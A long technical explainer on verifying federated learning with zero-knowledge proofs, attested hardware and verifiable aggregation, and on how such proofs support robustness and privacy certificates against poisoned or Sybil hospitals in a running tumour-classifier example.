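With a zero-knowledge proof, each hospital publishes a short string of data that anyone can check years later without seeing a scan, so an auditor does not have to trust a committee. Attested hardware also leaves lasting evidence by producing signed records of which programs ran. It takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but the auditor has to trust the company that made the chips.

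In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Garg, Goel and colleagues defined the goal as letting a model's owner prove that it trained the model to the correct specification without revealing the data or the final model. General-purpose proof systems can do this for any model in theory, but the team found that generating the proofs would take impractically long. Later work has made proofs practical for small models.

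### Turning a training step into a provable statement

The hospital first publishes a *commitment* to its scans, which fixes them without revealing them. It computes a fingerprint of each scan together with a secret random number, which stops anyone from confirming a guess about a scan. It then fingerprints the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until only one, the commitment, remains. With 1,000 scans this takes ten levels, so the hospital can show that a scan belongs to the set by supplying ten fingerprints. Inside a zero-knowledge proof, it can do this without revealing which scan it used. It also commits to the model's weights before and after each training step.

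Proof systems work with additions and multiplications of whole numbers, so the prover has to write the training step as a list of equations. Take the earlier model with a single weight, which predicts $wx$ and has a learning rate of 0.1. One training step on the record $(x, y)$ amounts to four equations:

$$p = wx, \qquad e = p - y, \qquad h = xe, \qquad 5w' = 5w - h.$$

Here $p$ is the prediction, $e$ its error and $w'$ the new weight. The last equation is the update rule $w' = w - 0.2h$, multiplied by five to remove the fraction. With $w = 1$, $x = 1$ and $y = 3$, the equations give $p = 1$, $e = -2$, $h = -2$ and $w' = 1.4$, as before. The hospital keeps $x$ and $y$ secret and proves that it knows values that satisfy all four equations and match its commitment. It cannot prove that the new weight is 1.5 unless its committed data contain a record that produces that weight.

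Additions take the prover almost no work, so proving time depends mainly on the number of multiplications between secret values. The example has two, while training LeNet, a small digit recogniser, on a batch of 50 images takes roughly 60 million. The prover can avoid most of this work because checking a product of two large matrices is easier than computing it. To check that $AB = C$ for matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, one can pick a random vector $r$ and compare $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. This takes three million multiplications instead of a billion, and a wrong $C$ almost never passes.

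Rounding and comparisons are harder to express as equations. The prover stores a number such as 1.4142 as the whole number 14,142. Multiplying two such numbers doubles the number of decimals, so the prover has to round the result, which additions and multiplications alone cannot express. Instead, the prover supplies the rounded value and the remainder, and proves that the remainder lies in the allowed range. The prover usually does this by writing the remainder in binary and showing that each digit $b$ satisfies $b(1-b) = 0$, which only 0 and 1 do. Many networks also use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and proving the sign of a number takes similar effort. One ReLU can therefore add dozens of equations, while a multiplication adds one. Newer systems avoid some of these equations by looking values up in a table.

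This exact arithmetic removes the hardware noise that makes results differ when training is re-run, so the check needs no tolerance that a forger could exploit. But the hospital must also train in whole-number arithmetic, or the proof will not match its update.

The prover then encodes the equations as polynomials, two of which are identical only if every equation holds. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ can agree at no more than $d$ points, so comparing them at one random point is enough. If the degree is a million and there are $2^{128}$ points to choose from, a false claim passes the check with a probability of about 3 in $10^{33}$. The prover derives the point from a fingerprint of everything it has committed to so far, so no verifier is needed to pick it. This technique is called *Fiat–Shamir*, and it lets anyone check the finished proof at any time.

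To cover a whole round, the hospital chains the steps, so that each starts from the committed weights the previous one produced and the first starts from the round's shared model. The zkPPFL system, as Rizzini and colleagues describe it, proves small pieces separately and adds short proofs that link them. A classifier of iris flowers, trained on 75 samples for 1,200 iterations, required 90,000 pieces. Rizzini and colleagues see more promise in *folding* schemes such as Nova, in which each step extends one running proof, so the time to check the proof does not grow with the number of steps.

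The server must also prove that the new shared model is the old one plus the weighted sum of exactly the updates the hospitals committed to. Otherwise the company could collect 100 valid proofs and release an unrelated model.

For logistic regression and other models with a convex loss, the prover can leave the training steps out of the proof and show only that the final weights are close to the minimum of the loss on the committed data. A deep network such as the tumour classifier would need a proof of the steps.

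### Falafel: a proof for the whole federated process

*Falafel* (Bontekoe, Bootsma et al., 2026) presents a proof of training for deep networks trained by clients and a central server. The proof covers the clients' local training steps and the server's weight update, and the scheme adds a trusted auditor to address the authenticity of the data. An outside verifier can then check the process from the dataset to the final model without learning anything extra about the local data or the intermediate local models. The scheme also stays secure during training if participants break the protocol's rules.

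Proving one training round of LeNet, which usually has about 62,000 weights, took roughly 150 seconds and produced a 70 kB proof. At that rate, 200 rounds would take a little over eight hours and produce 14 MB of proofs. Earlier proofs of training took about as long to generate but were 10 to 15 times larger, so they would have needed 140 to 210 MB for the same 200 rounds.

Several earlier systems choose the random point in Fiat–Shamir with *arithmetic hash functions*, a newer type of fingerprint that takes little computation inside a proof. Cryptographers have studied these functions for less time than the standard ones, and a weakness could allow forged proofs. Falafel, by Bontekoe and colleagues, does not use them for this purpose. It consists of separate proofs that share commitments, so the work can run in parallel and developers can replace one component without redesigning the others.

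The trusted auditor's usefulness depends on what the auditor checks. In the 100-hospital example, an auditor who only confirms that the scans come from a hospital's archive would approve the relabelled tumour scans. An auditor who has radiologists look at the scans could catch the relabelling. This would still expose the data to fewer people than repeated re-runs, since one inspection before training could be enough.

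The main limit is model size. According to Rizzini and colleagues, the best proofs of training outside federated learning handle models of up to around ten million weights and take less than a second to check. Proving is much slower, with reported times of 6 to 22 minutes for a single training step on mid-sized image classifiers. If each hospital took 100 steps in each of 200 rounds, proving all 20,000 steps one after another would take between 83 and 306 days. Once training has finished, a hospital knows all the intermediate weights, so it could prove different steps on different machines. If each hospital had its own 100 machines, the proofs would take one to three days.

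Rizzini and colleagues give three reasons why proving training takes so much computation. A training step includes a backward pass as well as a forward one, and takes roughly 100 times as much computation to prove as a single prediction. Functions like ReLU do not fit the proof's equations well. Layers of very different shapes force the prover to pad the data.

Fine-tuning with LoRA could avoid part of the problem because it trains only a small set of added weights, so the proof has much less to cover. Rizzini and colleagues cite work from 2025 that used this to extend proofs of training to large language models. In that design, the same proof shows which data the trainer committed to, that it clipped gradients as agreed, and which round the training step belongs to, with almost no added overhead. But the proof would not detect a backdoor in the frozen weights.

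### Proving less than the training

A proof costs much less if it covers only the finished update. In ACORN, a protocol for secure aggregation, each client proves that it masked its update correctly, that every value lies in the allowed range, and that the update meets a further rule, such as a limit on its length. Rizzini and colleagues collected the costs per client and round:

| Model and data | Client's proving time | Server's checking time |
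|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 3.9 s | 18 ms |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | 17.4 s | 72 ms |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 75.6 s | 286 ms |
| Text model, Shakespeare | 226 s | Not reported |

Each proof is about 2 kB. For ResNet-20, a server checking 500 clients one after another would need about 143 seconds per round. On LeNet, the size proof takes roughly a ninth of Falafel's proving time, though the measurements used different machines and set-ups. The gap is smaller than one might expect, given how much more a proof of training establishes.

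*EIFFeL* supports a wider choice of rules. A developer can use any check on a single update that additions and multiplications with public parameters can express. This excludes rules such as Krum and the median, which compare updates with one another. Because several clients check each update in pieces, the proof can be lighter than a general-purpose one. The chance that a false update passes is at most

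$$\frac{2M - 2}{|\mathbb{F}|},$$

where $M$ is the number of multiplications in the check and $|\mathbb{F}|$ is the number of values in the number system, which has to be much larger.

Some of the verifying clients may lie, so the pieces include redundancy. If up to $m$ clients may be malicious, the sender hides each value in a random polynomial of degree $m$ and gives every other client one point on it. Any $m + 1$ correct points determine the polynomial, while $m$ or fewer reveal nothing about the value. An error-correcting code recovers the polynomial even when some points are wrong. With 100 clients and no dropouts, this tolerates up to 32 malicious ones.

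The server can then drop invalid updates and continue with the others. If a protocol could only detect that something was wrong, without identifying the invalid updates, the server would have to abandon the round, and one malicious client could block training indefinitely. With 100 clients, 10 of which sent poisoned updates, an MNIST classifier reached the same accuracy as one trained without poisoning, and each iteration took 2.4 seconds.

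EIFFeL keeps updates private even from a malicious server, but its integrity guarantee assumes an honest one. The paper argues that a server gains nothing by accepting invalid updates into its own model. That is reasonable for a company protecting itself from participating hospitals, but an auditor may suspect the company itself of wanting a backdoor.

Clients can also prove that their trained models reach a certain accuracy, as in VerifBFL. For a small digit recogniser, generating the proof took about 82 seconds and checking it took 0.64 seconds. Such a proof exposes a lazy client that sends random numbers, but not one that plants a backdoor without lowering the accuracy.

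#### That the server summed correctly

Checking the server takes less work than checking training, because adding updates is much simpler. *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that attaches a tag to each update and lets the server add up the tags along with the updates.

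A toy version shows the principle. Suppose the hospitals share a secret number, 7, and each multiplies its update by 7 to get its tag. Hospital A has an update of 2 and a tag of 14, and hospital B has 3 and 21. The server returns a total of 5 with a total tag of 35, and each hospital checks that 7 × 5 = 35. To pass off 6 as the total, the server would need the tag 42, which it can't compute without the secret. (In the toy version the server could work out the 7 from the first honest total. The real scheme uses a separate signing key for each client, and its tags do not reveal the updates.)

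For a model with a million weights, a client needs about 2.8 seconds to create its tags and about 10 milliseconds to check the total. Combining the tags of 1,000 clients takes the server around 15 milliseconds. The tags add under 3 kB to each message. The updates must first be converted to whole numbers, so Bottoni and colleagues tested how rounding affects accuracy. Keeping four decimal places gave the same accuracy as ordinary training. With two, accuracy on CIFAR fell from 79% to 10%, the same as random guessing.

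The scheme needs a trusted party to generate the initial parameters, who can then go offline. The clients' verification keys are public, so an auditor with the totals and tags from each round could repeat the checks. If a check fails, the clients reject the round, but a company could still sabotage training by sending false totals in every round.

General-purpose proofs of the same sum require far more computation. In zkFL, which Rizzini and colleagues' comparison also covers, the server needed 15 minutes per round to prove that it had averaged the updates of 32 clients for ResNet-18, and checking the proof took 7.5 minutes. For the larger ResNet-50, proving took 55 minutes and checking took 27. The proof takes an encrypted copy of each update as a public input, so each client can confirm that the server included its update.

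A server that uses a robust aggregation rule must prove more than that it added the updates correctly. In the protocol of Lesaignoux and colleagues, the server uses cosine similarity to measure how closely the direction of each update matches what it expects. It excludes updates below a threshold and takes a weighted average of the rest. It proves each step against commitments that the clients published beforehand, so anybody can audit the result. The basic version fixes the threshold in advance, and other versions let it change during training. In tests against several poisoning attacks, the method lost little accuracy and avoided catastrophic failures.

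#### That a client took part

In *FedPoP*, clients that took part in training receive a joint signature on the final model and a shared secret key. To prove its participation to a company that offers the model, a client sends the joint signature and a fingerprint of the model, and shows that it holds the secret key without revealing it. The company cannot tell whether the same client has asked before.

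With 100 clients, of which at least 90 had to sign, the method added 0.97 seconds per round to secure aggregation. A proof took 0.06 seconds. Setting up the signature keys took 49 seconds, but the clients do this only once. The experiments used a small digit recogniser, and the security argument assumes that the server follows the protocol.

The fingerprint has to match exactly. If a company altered a single weight or briefly fine-tuned the model, the fingerprint would change and the hospital's proof would fail. FedPoP therefore works best with a company that has no reason to hide where its model came from.

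#### That the noise is genuine

A client that picks its own noise for differential privacy can send any update and claim that the difference from the true update is noise. A proof therefore has to show that the noise came from the right distribution. Rizzini and colleagues describe several methods. The client can commit to a random seed before training and derive the noise from it, or the proof can cover the entire generation of the noise. The client can also use a *verifiable random function*, which gives its owner exactly one random-looking output for each input and a proof that the output is correct. If the input is the round number, the client cannot keep generating noise until it gets a value that suits it.

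Committing to a seed does not by itself prevent such searching, because the client can test many seeds first. The seed should also depend on a number the client cannot choose, such as one the server announces after the commitment. If the server adds the noise, the same methods apply, but the proof is part of the aggregation step.

### Attested hardware

Attested hardware replaces the proof with a signature. When a program starts in the isolated part of the processor, the hardware computes a fingerprint $H$ of its code and settings. It then signs

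$$\mathrm{Sign}_{sk}\big(H(\text{code, settings}),\ \text{challenge},\ \text{extra data}\big),$$

where $sk$ is a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for. The verifier supplies a fresh challenge each time, as in Sentinel. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the agreed program.

*VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) argues that this ordinary form of attestation is a poor basis for claims about federated training. The signature describes the program only at launch, so it does not show which data the program later processed or whether the hospital skipped a cleaning step in round 17. The paper's other objection is that existing systems keep the attestation keys in the isolated memory, from which researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets, for example by observing side effects of the computation such as its timing. An attacker who obtains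 a key can sign false statements, so a leak also destroys the evidence of correctness.

The proposed solution is the *exclave*, an isolated environment that protects a program only against tampering, so the hospital that runs it can read everything inside. The signing key stays in a separate security processor and never enters memory that software can access. A leak therefore reveals nothing that would help an attacker forge a signature.

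VerifiableFL runs each federated training task in an exclave and produces a signed record containing fingerprints of the task's input, code and output. Suppose a hospital has to remove patients' names from its scans before training. One record shows that the cleaning program turned data A into data B. The next shows that the training program used data B and the shared model from round 17 to produce update U. A later record, from the company's server, shows that the aggregation program combined U with 99 other updates to produce the model for round 18.

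The auditor joins the records into a graph by matching outputs to inputs. If the hospital skips the cleaning, its training record lists data A as the input, so the auditor sees that the cleaning step is missing. If the company drops ten hospitals, its aggregation record has 90 inputs instead of 100. The auditor also checks that each record names an approved program and that each hospital's dataset stays the same across rounds. VerifiableFL assumes that any participant, including the company, may be malicious and that malicious participants may collude.

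Guo and colleagues built their system on NVFlare, NVIDIA's software for federated learning, and measured a loss of less than 12% in training speed. Exclaves need small changes to the manufacturers' proprietary firmware, so hardware with the full guarantee is not yet available to buy. The prototype instead runs on existing AMD processors with a software-visible substitute for the security processor. This gives slightly weaker security but similar speed, so the measured slowdown is a good estimate for an exclave.

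An exclave also does not protect privacy. The hospital loses nothing by being able to read its own machine's memory, because it already has the scans, but the company can read the updates that arrive at its server. VerifiableFL relies on differential privacy to limit what the updates reveal. Other hardware systems send the updates over an encrypted channel to isolated memory on the server, so they depend on that memory staying confidential.

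Exclaves remove the need for secrecy but not the need to trust the manufacturer. Every record would be worthless if the manufacturer signed false statements or a flaw let an attacker change a running program. Signatures also show only which program ran, so someone has to read the program to check that it does what the hospitals agreed. Rizzini and colleagues point out that this takes expertise, and that verification depends on services run by the manufacturer and on certificates that change over time. An auditor who examines the tumour classifier in ten years might therefore be unable to check the signatures.

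### Which claims the systems cover

Rizzini and colleagues distinguish seven claims, four about clients and three about the server. The table shows how many of their 13 systems address each claim. It also gives, as an example, the time per round for VerifiableFL in a test where four clients trained the language model GPT-2.

| Claim | Systems that address it | Time per round in VerifiableFL |
|---|---|---|
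| The client used the dataset it registered | 2 of 13 | 0.62 s |
| The client trained as agreed | 6 of 13 | 866 s |
| The update meets the stated rules, such as a size limit or added noise | 5 of 13 | 117 s |
| The client did not reuse evidence from another round | 1 of 13 | 0.69 s |
| The server accepted exactly the updates that passed the checks | 2 of 13 | 1.5 s |
| The server combined the accepted updates correctly | 10 of 13 | 5.0 s |
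| The server showed everyone the same result | 3 of 13 | 2.9 s |

The 866 seconds probably include the training itself, because the total slowdown was below 12%. There was also a one-time set-up of 257 seconds.

The claims that protocols prove least often are among those that add the least overhead. A client can rule out reused evidence just by including the round number and a fingerprint of the current shared model in its proof. The company can show that the auditor and the hospitals receive the same model by publishing a fingerprint of each round's model in a shared log that nobody can alter. Research has concentrated on correct aggregation, which is useful but doesn't verify what the clients did. Rizzini and colleagues argue that proving the missing claims would often add little overhead compared with the rest of the protocol.

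The six systems that address training cover it to different extents. One proves the training of a naive Bayes classifier, which is much simpler than a neural network, and zkPPFL handles only small models. SecureFL uses the clients' trusted hardware to protect only the final layers of the network. Sentinel only records the training.

Judging by the last column, VerifiableFL comes closest to covering everything. Rizzini and colleagues nevertheless conclude that no system meets all the guarantees, and note that no hardware on the market matches the most complete design. Falafel is not among the 13. According to its description, it covers local training and aggregation, as well as the data to the extent that its auditor can vouch for them.

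The seven claims do not cover every threat. None of the systems fully prevents one attacker from enrolling under many names or several clients from colluding. Poisoned data also pass every check if the client has registered them properly. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the statement it proves, but the finished model can still leak information about the scans, so the hospitals also need differential privacy or a similar protection.

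Zero-knowledge proofs can help show that a hospital did not train on a scan after the patient withdrew consent, which an ordinary training log cannot prove. The hospital commits to every record in every batch, then proves that none of them equals the withdrawn scan and that training on them gives exactly the reported update. Because the update must match exactly, the hospital cannot train on the scan and commit to a different record with a similar effect. The proof would not detect a cropped copy of the scan, because it only rules out records identical to the original.

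### Re-running, proofs and hardware compared

The table compares the three ways to check that a client trained as agreed. The model sizes in the last row come from different tasks, so they show what researchers have managed so far rather than fixed limits.

| | Re-running steps | Zero-knowledge proof | Attested hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the verifier has to trust** | That the sampled steps and the tolerance leave no room for a spoof, and that whoever re-runs the steps is honest | The cryptographic assumptions, the equations that describe training and, in some systems, a secret set-up | The manufacturer, the chip's resistance to tampering and the approved program |
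| **Who sees the data** | The verifier, unless a committee or trusted hardware re-runs the steps | Nobody outside the client | Nobody outside the client, if the client trains on its own hardware |
| **Cost to the client** | Storing checkpoints, and 9% to 60% more training time if results have to match exactly | About 150 s per round for LeNet; 6 to 22 minutes per step for mid-sized image classifiers | Less than 12% in VerifiableFL |
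| **Cost to the verifier** | Repeating every audited step, at a much higher cost if the data stay hidden | Under a second in the best systems | Checking signatures and matching records |
| **Largest model in a federated test** | 600 million weights, of which only small add-ons were trained | LeNet, about 62,000 weights | GPT-2, at least 124 million weights |
| **Largest model elsewhere** | 14 billion weights, fine-tuned with LoRA | About 10 million weights, or a language model with LoRA | Not compared here |

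Guo and colleagues dismiss zero-knowledge proofs as impractical for federated training because they multiply the computation by orders of magnitude. The figures for a tumour classifier with 24 million weights support this view. For a small model that hospitals train in a few hundred rounds, however, a night of proving is acceptable, and the hospitals need no special chips. Rizzini and colleagues also value proofs because anyone can check them, whereas only those who trust the manufacturer can rely on signatures from attested hardware.

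The methods also fail differently. If an attacker extracts the signing key from one hospital's processor, the auditor has to doubt everything that processor signed but can still use the records from other hospitals. A flaw in the equations behind a zero-knowledge proof affects every client at once. For example, if a developer forgets a range check on a rounding remainder, any hospital that notices can choose a remainder that lets it prove a false update. Publishing the equations lets outsiders look for such mistakes before training begins, just as they can read the program approved for an exclave.

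A federation can use different methods to verify different claims. The hospitals could train on attested hardware, prove cryptographically that each update is within the size limit, and use Bottoni and colleagues' tags to check the company's totals. If an attacker forged one hospital's hardware records, the size limit would still restrict the damage from a forged update, because the proof of that limit does not depend on the chip.

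## Proving that a certified training procedure was followed

A robustness certificate depends on training and prediction having run as described and on the attack having stayed within the stated limit. For CRFL, whose certificate relies on clipping and noise, Xie and colleagues formally assume that the whole system follows the published algorithms. An auditor who did not watch the training needs evidence that each condition was met, and a proof about some other part of the process does not provide it.

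Work on these certificates rarely covers which proofs would support them, so the matching in the table and the arguments for it below are inferences from the theorems, not published results.

| Certificate | Condition | What could establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | Nobody changes the groups after training begins | A published list of hospitals and a public grouping rule |
| Voting | Each model comes only from its own group's updates | A proof of correct aggregation for every group |
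| Voting | The vote count is right | Access to the models, or a proof of each prediction |
| Clipping and noise | The server clipped the model and added noise in every round | A proof from the server, or attested hardware |
| Clipping and noise | Attackers kept to a known scaling factor, number of steps and learning rate | A proof of training from every client |
| Clipping and noise | Attackers altered a limited share of their data by a limited amount, in one round | Inspection of the data |
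| Differential privacy | No client's update exceeded the cap | A proof from the server, or a size proof from every client |
| Differential privacy | The server picked clients at random and added fresh noise | Public randomness and a proof of how the noise arose |
| Differential privacy | The scores are averages over enough independent training runs | Proofs for every run |
| All three | There were no more malicious clients than the limit | Identity checks and visits |

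### Voting: evidence about the server

Suppose the 100 hospitals form 25 groups, and each group's classifier labels a scan "tumour", "clear" or "unclear". For one scan, 19 vote "tumour", four vote "clear" and two vote "unclear". A tie would go to "tumour" because "clear" has the higher class index. Half of 19 − 4 is 7.5, which rounds down to a certified security level of 7. Seven malicious hospitals could at worst bring the vote to 12 for "tumour" and 11 for "clear", while eight could make it 11 for "tumour" and 12 for "clear".

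This calculation already assumes that a malicious hospital fully controls its group's classifier, so the level is the same whether or not the hospital proves that it trained correctly. A new theorem might use such proofs to justify a higher level, since a hospital that has to train as agreed has less influence on its group.

The company that runs the server is another matter. It could ignore the hospitals' updates and train all 25 classifiers itself. They might then vote 25 to 0, which would certify the label against 12 malicious hospitals, although the only dishonest party was the company. To rule this out, the auditor needs evidence at three points:

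1. Before training, the company publishes the hospitals' IDs, the hash function and the training seeds. Anyone can then recompute the groups.
2. In every round, it proves that it combined each group's updates correctly. With the tags of Bottoni and colleagues, checking 25 groups over 200 rounds takes about 50 seconds for a model with a million weights.
3. After training, it hands over the 25 models so that the auditor can count the votes. If the models are secret, it can prove each prediction instead. Rizzini and colleagues' figures for mid-sized image classifiers suggest very roughly two to six minutes of proving per scan.

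The certificate requires honest groups to produce the same model whether or not other groups are attacked, but training on graphics processors is not fully repeatable even with fixed seeds. The argument can still hold if the rounding noise in honest groups is independent of the attackers, because the real run can then be compared with a hypothetical one in which those groups had the same noise. But an attacker who knocks hospitals in other groups offline changes those groups' models, and the vote formula does not count this. A record of which hospitals took part in each round would at least show the auditor where this might have happened.

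### Clipping and noise: evidence about the clients too

CRFL's certified radius depends on what the attacker did, so a client's proof of training is useful. The table uses the earlier digit example, with 20 clients, one of them malicious, and adjusted vote shares of 0.7 and 0.1. A proof of training fixes the scaling factor at 1, the number of local steps at 30 and the learning rate at 0.001.

| Evidence and remaining assumptions | Certified radius |
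|---|---|
| No proof and no assumption about scaling | 0 |
| No proof; scaling of at most 10, 5% of each batch altered, one round | 1.29 |
| Proof of training; 5% of each batch altered, one round | 12.9 |
| Proof of training; any share altered, one round | 0.64 |
| Proof of training; any share altered, 100 rounds | about 0.006 |

The proof improves the radius tenfold, but when the auditor drops the assumptions about the data, the radius shrinks by a larger factor. A radius of 0.006 covers a change of less than two of the 256 grey levels in a single pixel.

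If each client must train on the same registered dataset in every round, the last row is the realistic case. A hospital that altered its scans before registering them then attacks in every round. The rule that stops a hospital from swapping its data partway through training therefore breaks CRFL's assumption of a one-round attack.

Authenticated inputs could narrow the gap. *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (2024) describes an earlier system, ADSNARK, for proving computations on authenticated data while keeping the data private. If the scanner signed every image, a hospital could prove that it trained on unaltered images. The signature would not cover the labels, which come from a radiologist, so a hospital that relabelled tumour scans would still pass.

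The proof must also be precise enough to catch errors that would break the guarantee. With noise of 0.01 per weight and vote shares of 0.7 and 0.1, the shared model can move by at most about 0.008 before the guarantee fails. One client among 20 causes that movement if its update is wrong by 0.16. A re-run check with a tolerance above 0.16 would let a client move the model to that limit without altering any data. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this because their arithmetic is exact.

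Along with its training, a hospital could also prove that none of its records is longer than CRFL's formula assumes. No proof can make the loss convex, as the formula also requires, because that depends on the kind of model.

### Differential privacy: evidence about caps and noise

Xie and colleagues' work on certificates from privacy assumes an honest server for client-level privacy. As with voting, a client's proof of training adds nothing in this setting, but a proof of its update's size can be essential. Under secure aggregation, the server cannot see individual updates to cap them, so clients have to prove that they stayed within the cap. With record-level privacy, the auditor needs a proof of clipping and noise from every client.

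A company has a motive to cheat because noise makes its model worse. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lists typical ways to cheat: weakening the clipping, reducing the noise, reusing it or making it predictable, using larger batches than declared, and applying the protection only in some steps. Each can make the true $\varepsilon$ larger than the stated one. In the earlier example, a prediction with scores of 0.8 and 0.1 tolerated two malicious hospitals at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. If the company secretly halved the noise, $\varepsilon$ would roughly double, and the prediction would tolerate only one.

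The proof has to show that the noise in different rounds is independent, so checking each round separately is not enough. Suppose the company adds a random vector $z$ in one round and $-z$ in the next. Each vector has exactly the right distribution, but the two cancel.

Certified predictions also need many training runs. At Falafel's speed, proving 1,000 runs of 200 rounds on LeNet one after another would take about 347 days. The auditor would also have to check that the company did not train 1,100 models and leave out the 100 whose predictions disagreed.

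### Random numbers that the company could choose

Voting has a similar problem. Cao and colleagues repeated an FLCert experiment with 50 pairs of seeds, one for the hash function and one for training, and certified accuracy varied little. But instead of drawing seeds at random, a company that wanted a borderline scan labelled "clear" could try one grouping of hospitals after another until most classifiers gave that label. The deterministic variant's certificate would still be true, since it holds for any fixed grouping. But it guarantees only that a few hospitals did not sway the label, so it would not reveal that the company had done so by choosing the grouping.

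In the random variant, selectively discarding classifiers can make the certificate itself false. Suppose 60% of all possible groups of four hospitals would produce a classifier that votes "tumour" and 40% one that votes "clear". The label is then safe against two malicious hospitals. The company trains 700 classifiers, of which 420 vote "tumour". It discards 200 of the others without disclosing this and reports 420 votes out of 500. With 10,000 test scans and the usual error of 0.001, the statistical lower bound on the "tumour" share is about 0.74, which appears to certify the label against six malicious hospitals.

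The company should therefore derive the groups from a public random number that nobody knows until registration has closed. It should also publish a fingerprint of each model before anyone counts the votes, and the number of fingerprints must equal the number of groups.

*Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) shows, for noise on test inputs, that whoever controls the random numbers can also push a smoothing certificate's radius up or down. The certificate is also no longer justified if the noise comes from a fixed seed that the attacker knows, according to *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023). In that study's experiments, knowing the noise hardly helped attackers when the classifier used at least five noisy copies, so this weakness may be mostly theoretical. For CRFL, the company could still commit to the seed for its 1,000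 noisy copies before training and reveal it afterwards.

Even a correct proof of the standard calculation can certify something false, because computers round numbers. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) presents a simple classifier that receives wrong certificates for this reason, along with a corrected method. The auditor has to check whether the company's proof covers the standard method or the corrected one.

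### Systems that prove a certificate

*Verifiable Differential Privacy* (2022) formally defines what such a system should do for privacy. One or more provers run a differentially private calculation and convince a verifier that they ran it correctly, and the verifier learns nothing else. With several provers, the definition also covers committees in which no single member sees the data.

Testing the finished model cannot replace verifying how it was trained. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) shows that black-box audits cannot verify that a training algorithm satisfies any differential privacy guarantee. It also presents a training method whose guarantee takes less computation to verify than the fastest known training algorithm takes to run. With $n$ records and $d$ weights, the verifier needs $n$ gradients and $d\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ random numbers. For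 the linear digit classifier, with 60,000 images and 7,840 weights, this means one pass over the data and about 125,000 random numbers. The method applies to convex problems, so it would not work for the tumour classifier.

Confidential-DPproof applies to ordinary private training. According to *PAC to the Future* (2026), it uses zero-knowledge proofs to show an auditor that a model had the promised privacy guarantee during training, without revealing the data or the model. *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* notes that such proofs are so large that the method needs an interactive exchange with heavy communication. Ge and colleagues add that cryptographic proofs can multiply computation by more than 1,000 even for models with ten million weights.

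Ge and colleagues instead use attested hardware, and their method works with older graphics processors. The isolated part of an ordinary processor keeps the model and the random numbers, adds the noise and updates the weights. An untrusted graphics processor computes the gradients, clips them and adds them up, and the isolated part recomputes a random sample of this work. On language-model tasks, the method was 4.4% to 14.9% slower than unverified private training. Running everything inside the isolated part was eight to nine times slower.

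A company could still forge a few gradients. Ge and colleagues tried three attacks that steer the model towards one trained without privacy. With fewer than 50 forged steps, about 1% of training or less, the attacks brought little or no gain in accuracy and no measurable extra leakage. Checking about 6% of the steps would give a 95% chance of detecting a company that forged 50. But Ge and colleagues stress that they tested only these attacks, which aim for a more accurate model. A company that wants a backdoor might need fewer forged steps. An attacker could also exploit the tolerance for rounding differences, so Ge and colleagues keep a running total of the deviations they allow, to stop many small ones from adding up unnoticed.

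Their system covers one company that holds all the data. The server in client-level federated learning should be easier to verify because it only caps the size of updates, adds them up and draws noise. The isolated part of a processor could do all of this without a graphics processor, so the checks could be complete instead of sampled.

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, the closest equivalent for robustness. PANDA lets a company prove that no small change to a given input alters the label a secret model assigns. It uses CROWN, a method that bounds each nonlinear function in the network between two straight lines and carries these bounds through to the output. Suppose a value $z$ entering a ReLU lies between −1 and 2. The line $\tfrac{2}{3}(z+1)$ meets the ReLU at both ends of this interval and lies above it in between, so it is a valid upper bound.

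Finding good lines takes a long search, so PANDA searches outside the proof and proves only that the lines satisfy four inequalities per function. For a network with 2.9 million weights, generating the proof takes five minutes and verifying it takes ten seconds. An earlier system for fairness, a related property, handled only about 100 weights.

PANDA's certificate covers altered test inputs, not poisoned training. There seems to be no published system that proves a voting certificate or CRFL's radius. The pieces needed to prove a voting certificate exist, because the certificate requires only the grouping, the sums, the predictions and one subtraction.

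### Eight hospitals that do not exist

Suppose that the company in the example of 19 votes to 4 has proved all of this correctly, but an outsider has registered eight fake hospitals. Each one follows the agreed training procedure, using scans with false labels. Every proof of training passes, the updates are within the size limit, and the totals are right. If the eight fake hospitals are in eight different groups, a run without the false labels might have produced 11 votes for "tumour" and 12 for "clear". The certificate for seven malicious hospitals remains true, but it does not apply to this model, which was trained with eight.

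Hashing assigns identities to groups at random, so eight identities land in eight different groups about 29% of the time. With ten identities, the chance of reaching at least eight groups is about 82%. The outsider can pick the groups in advance if it knows the hash function and can choose the IDs.

Statistical defences against Sybils, the multiple false identities of a single attacker, look for clients that behave alike. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) introduced FoolsGold, which lowers the learning rate of clients whose contributions are similar. An attacker can respond by making the identities behave differently. *Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning* (2020) notes that adding noise to updates also makes Sybils difficult to detect. A privacy mechanism that limits each client's influence may therefore make it harder to count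 the clients.

Checking identities at registration works better. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested a gate that admits only authorised participants. The gate rejected every false identity (Sybil), and the model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.873, against 0.874 without an attack. Without the gate, even median aggregation failed when half the participants were Sybils. Limits on update size did not expose Sybils that trained on real records with flipped labels, because they followed the same training procedure as honest clients.

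The gate does not stop a real hospital from attacking. The server weighted clients by dataset size. When the largest registered client flipped its labels, the AUC stayed near 0.88 in two runs but fell to 0.48 in the third, slightly worse than guessing. When the two largest flipped theirs, the AUC fell to about 0.2 in two of three runs.

A licence also doesn't show who controls a hospital. Eight genuine hospitals with one owner could do the same damage as the eight false ones. FLCert could handle this by hashing the owner's ID instead of the hospital's. All of an owner's hospitals would then be in one group and could change only one vote. The groups would be less equal in size, and a large chain might fill a group by itself.

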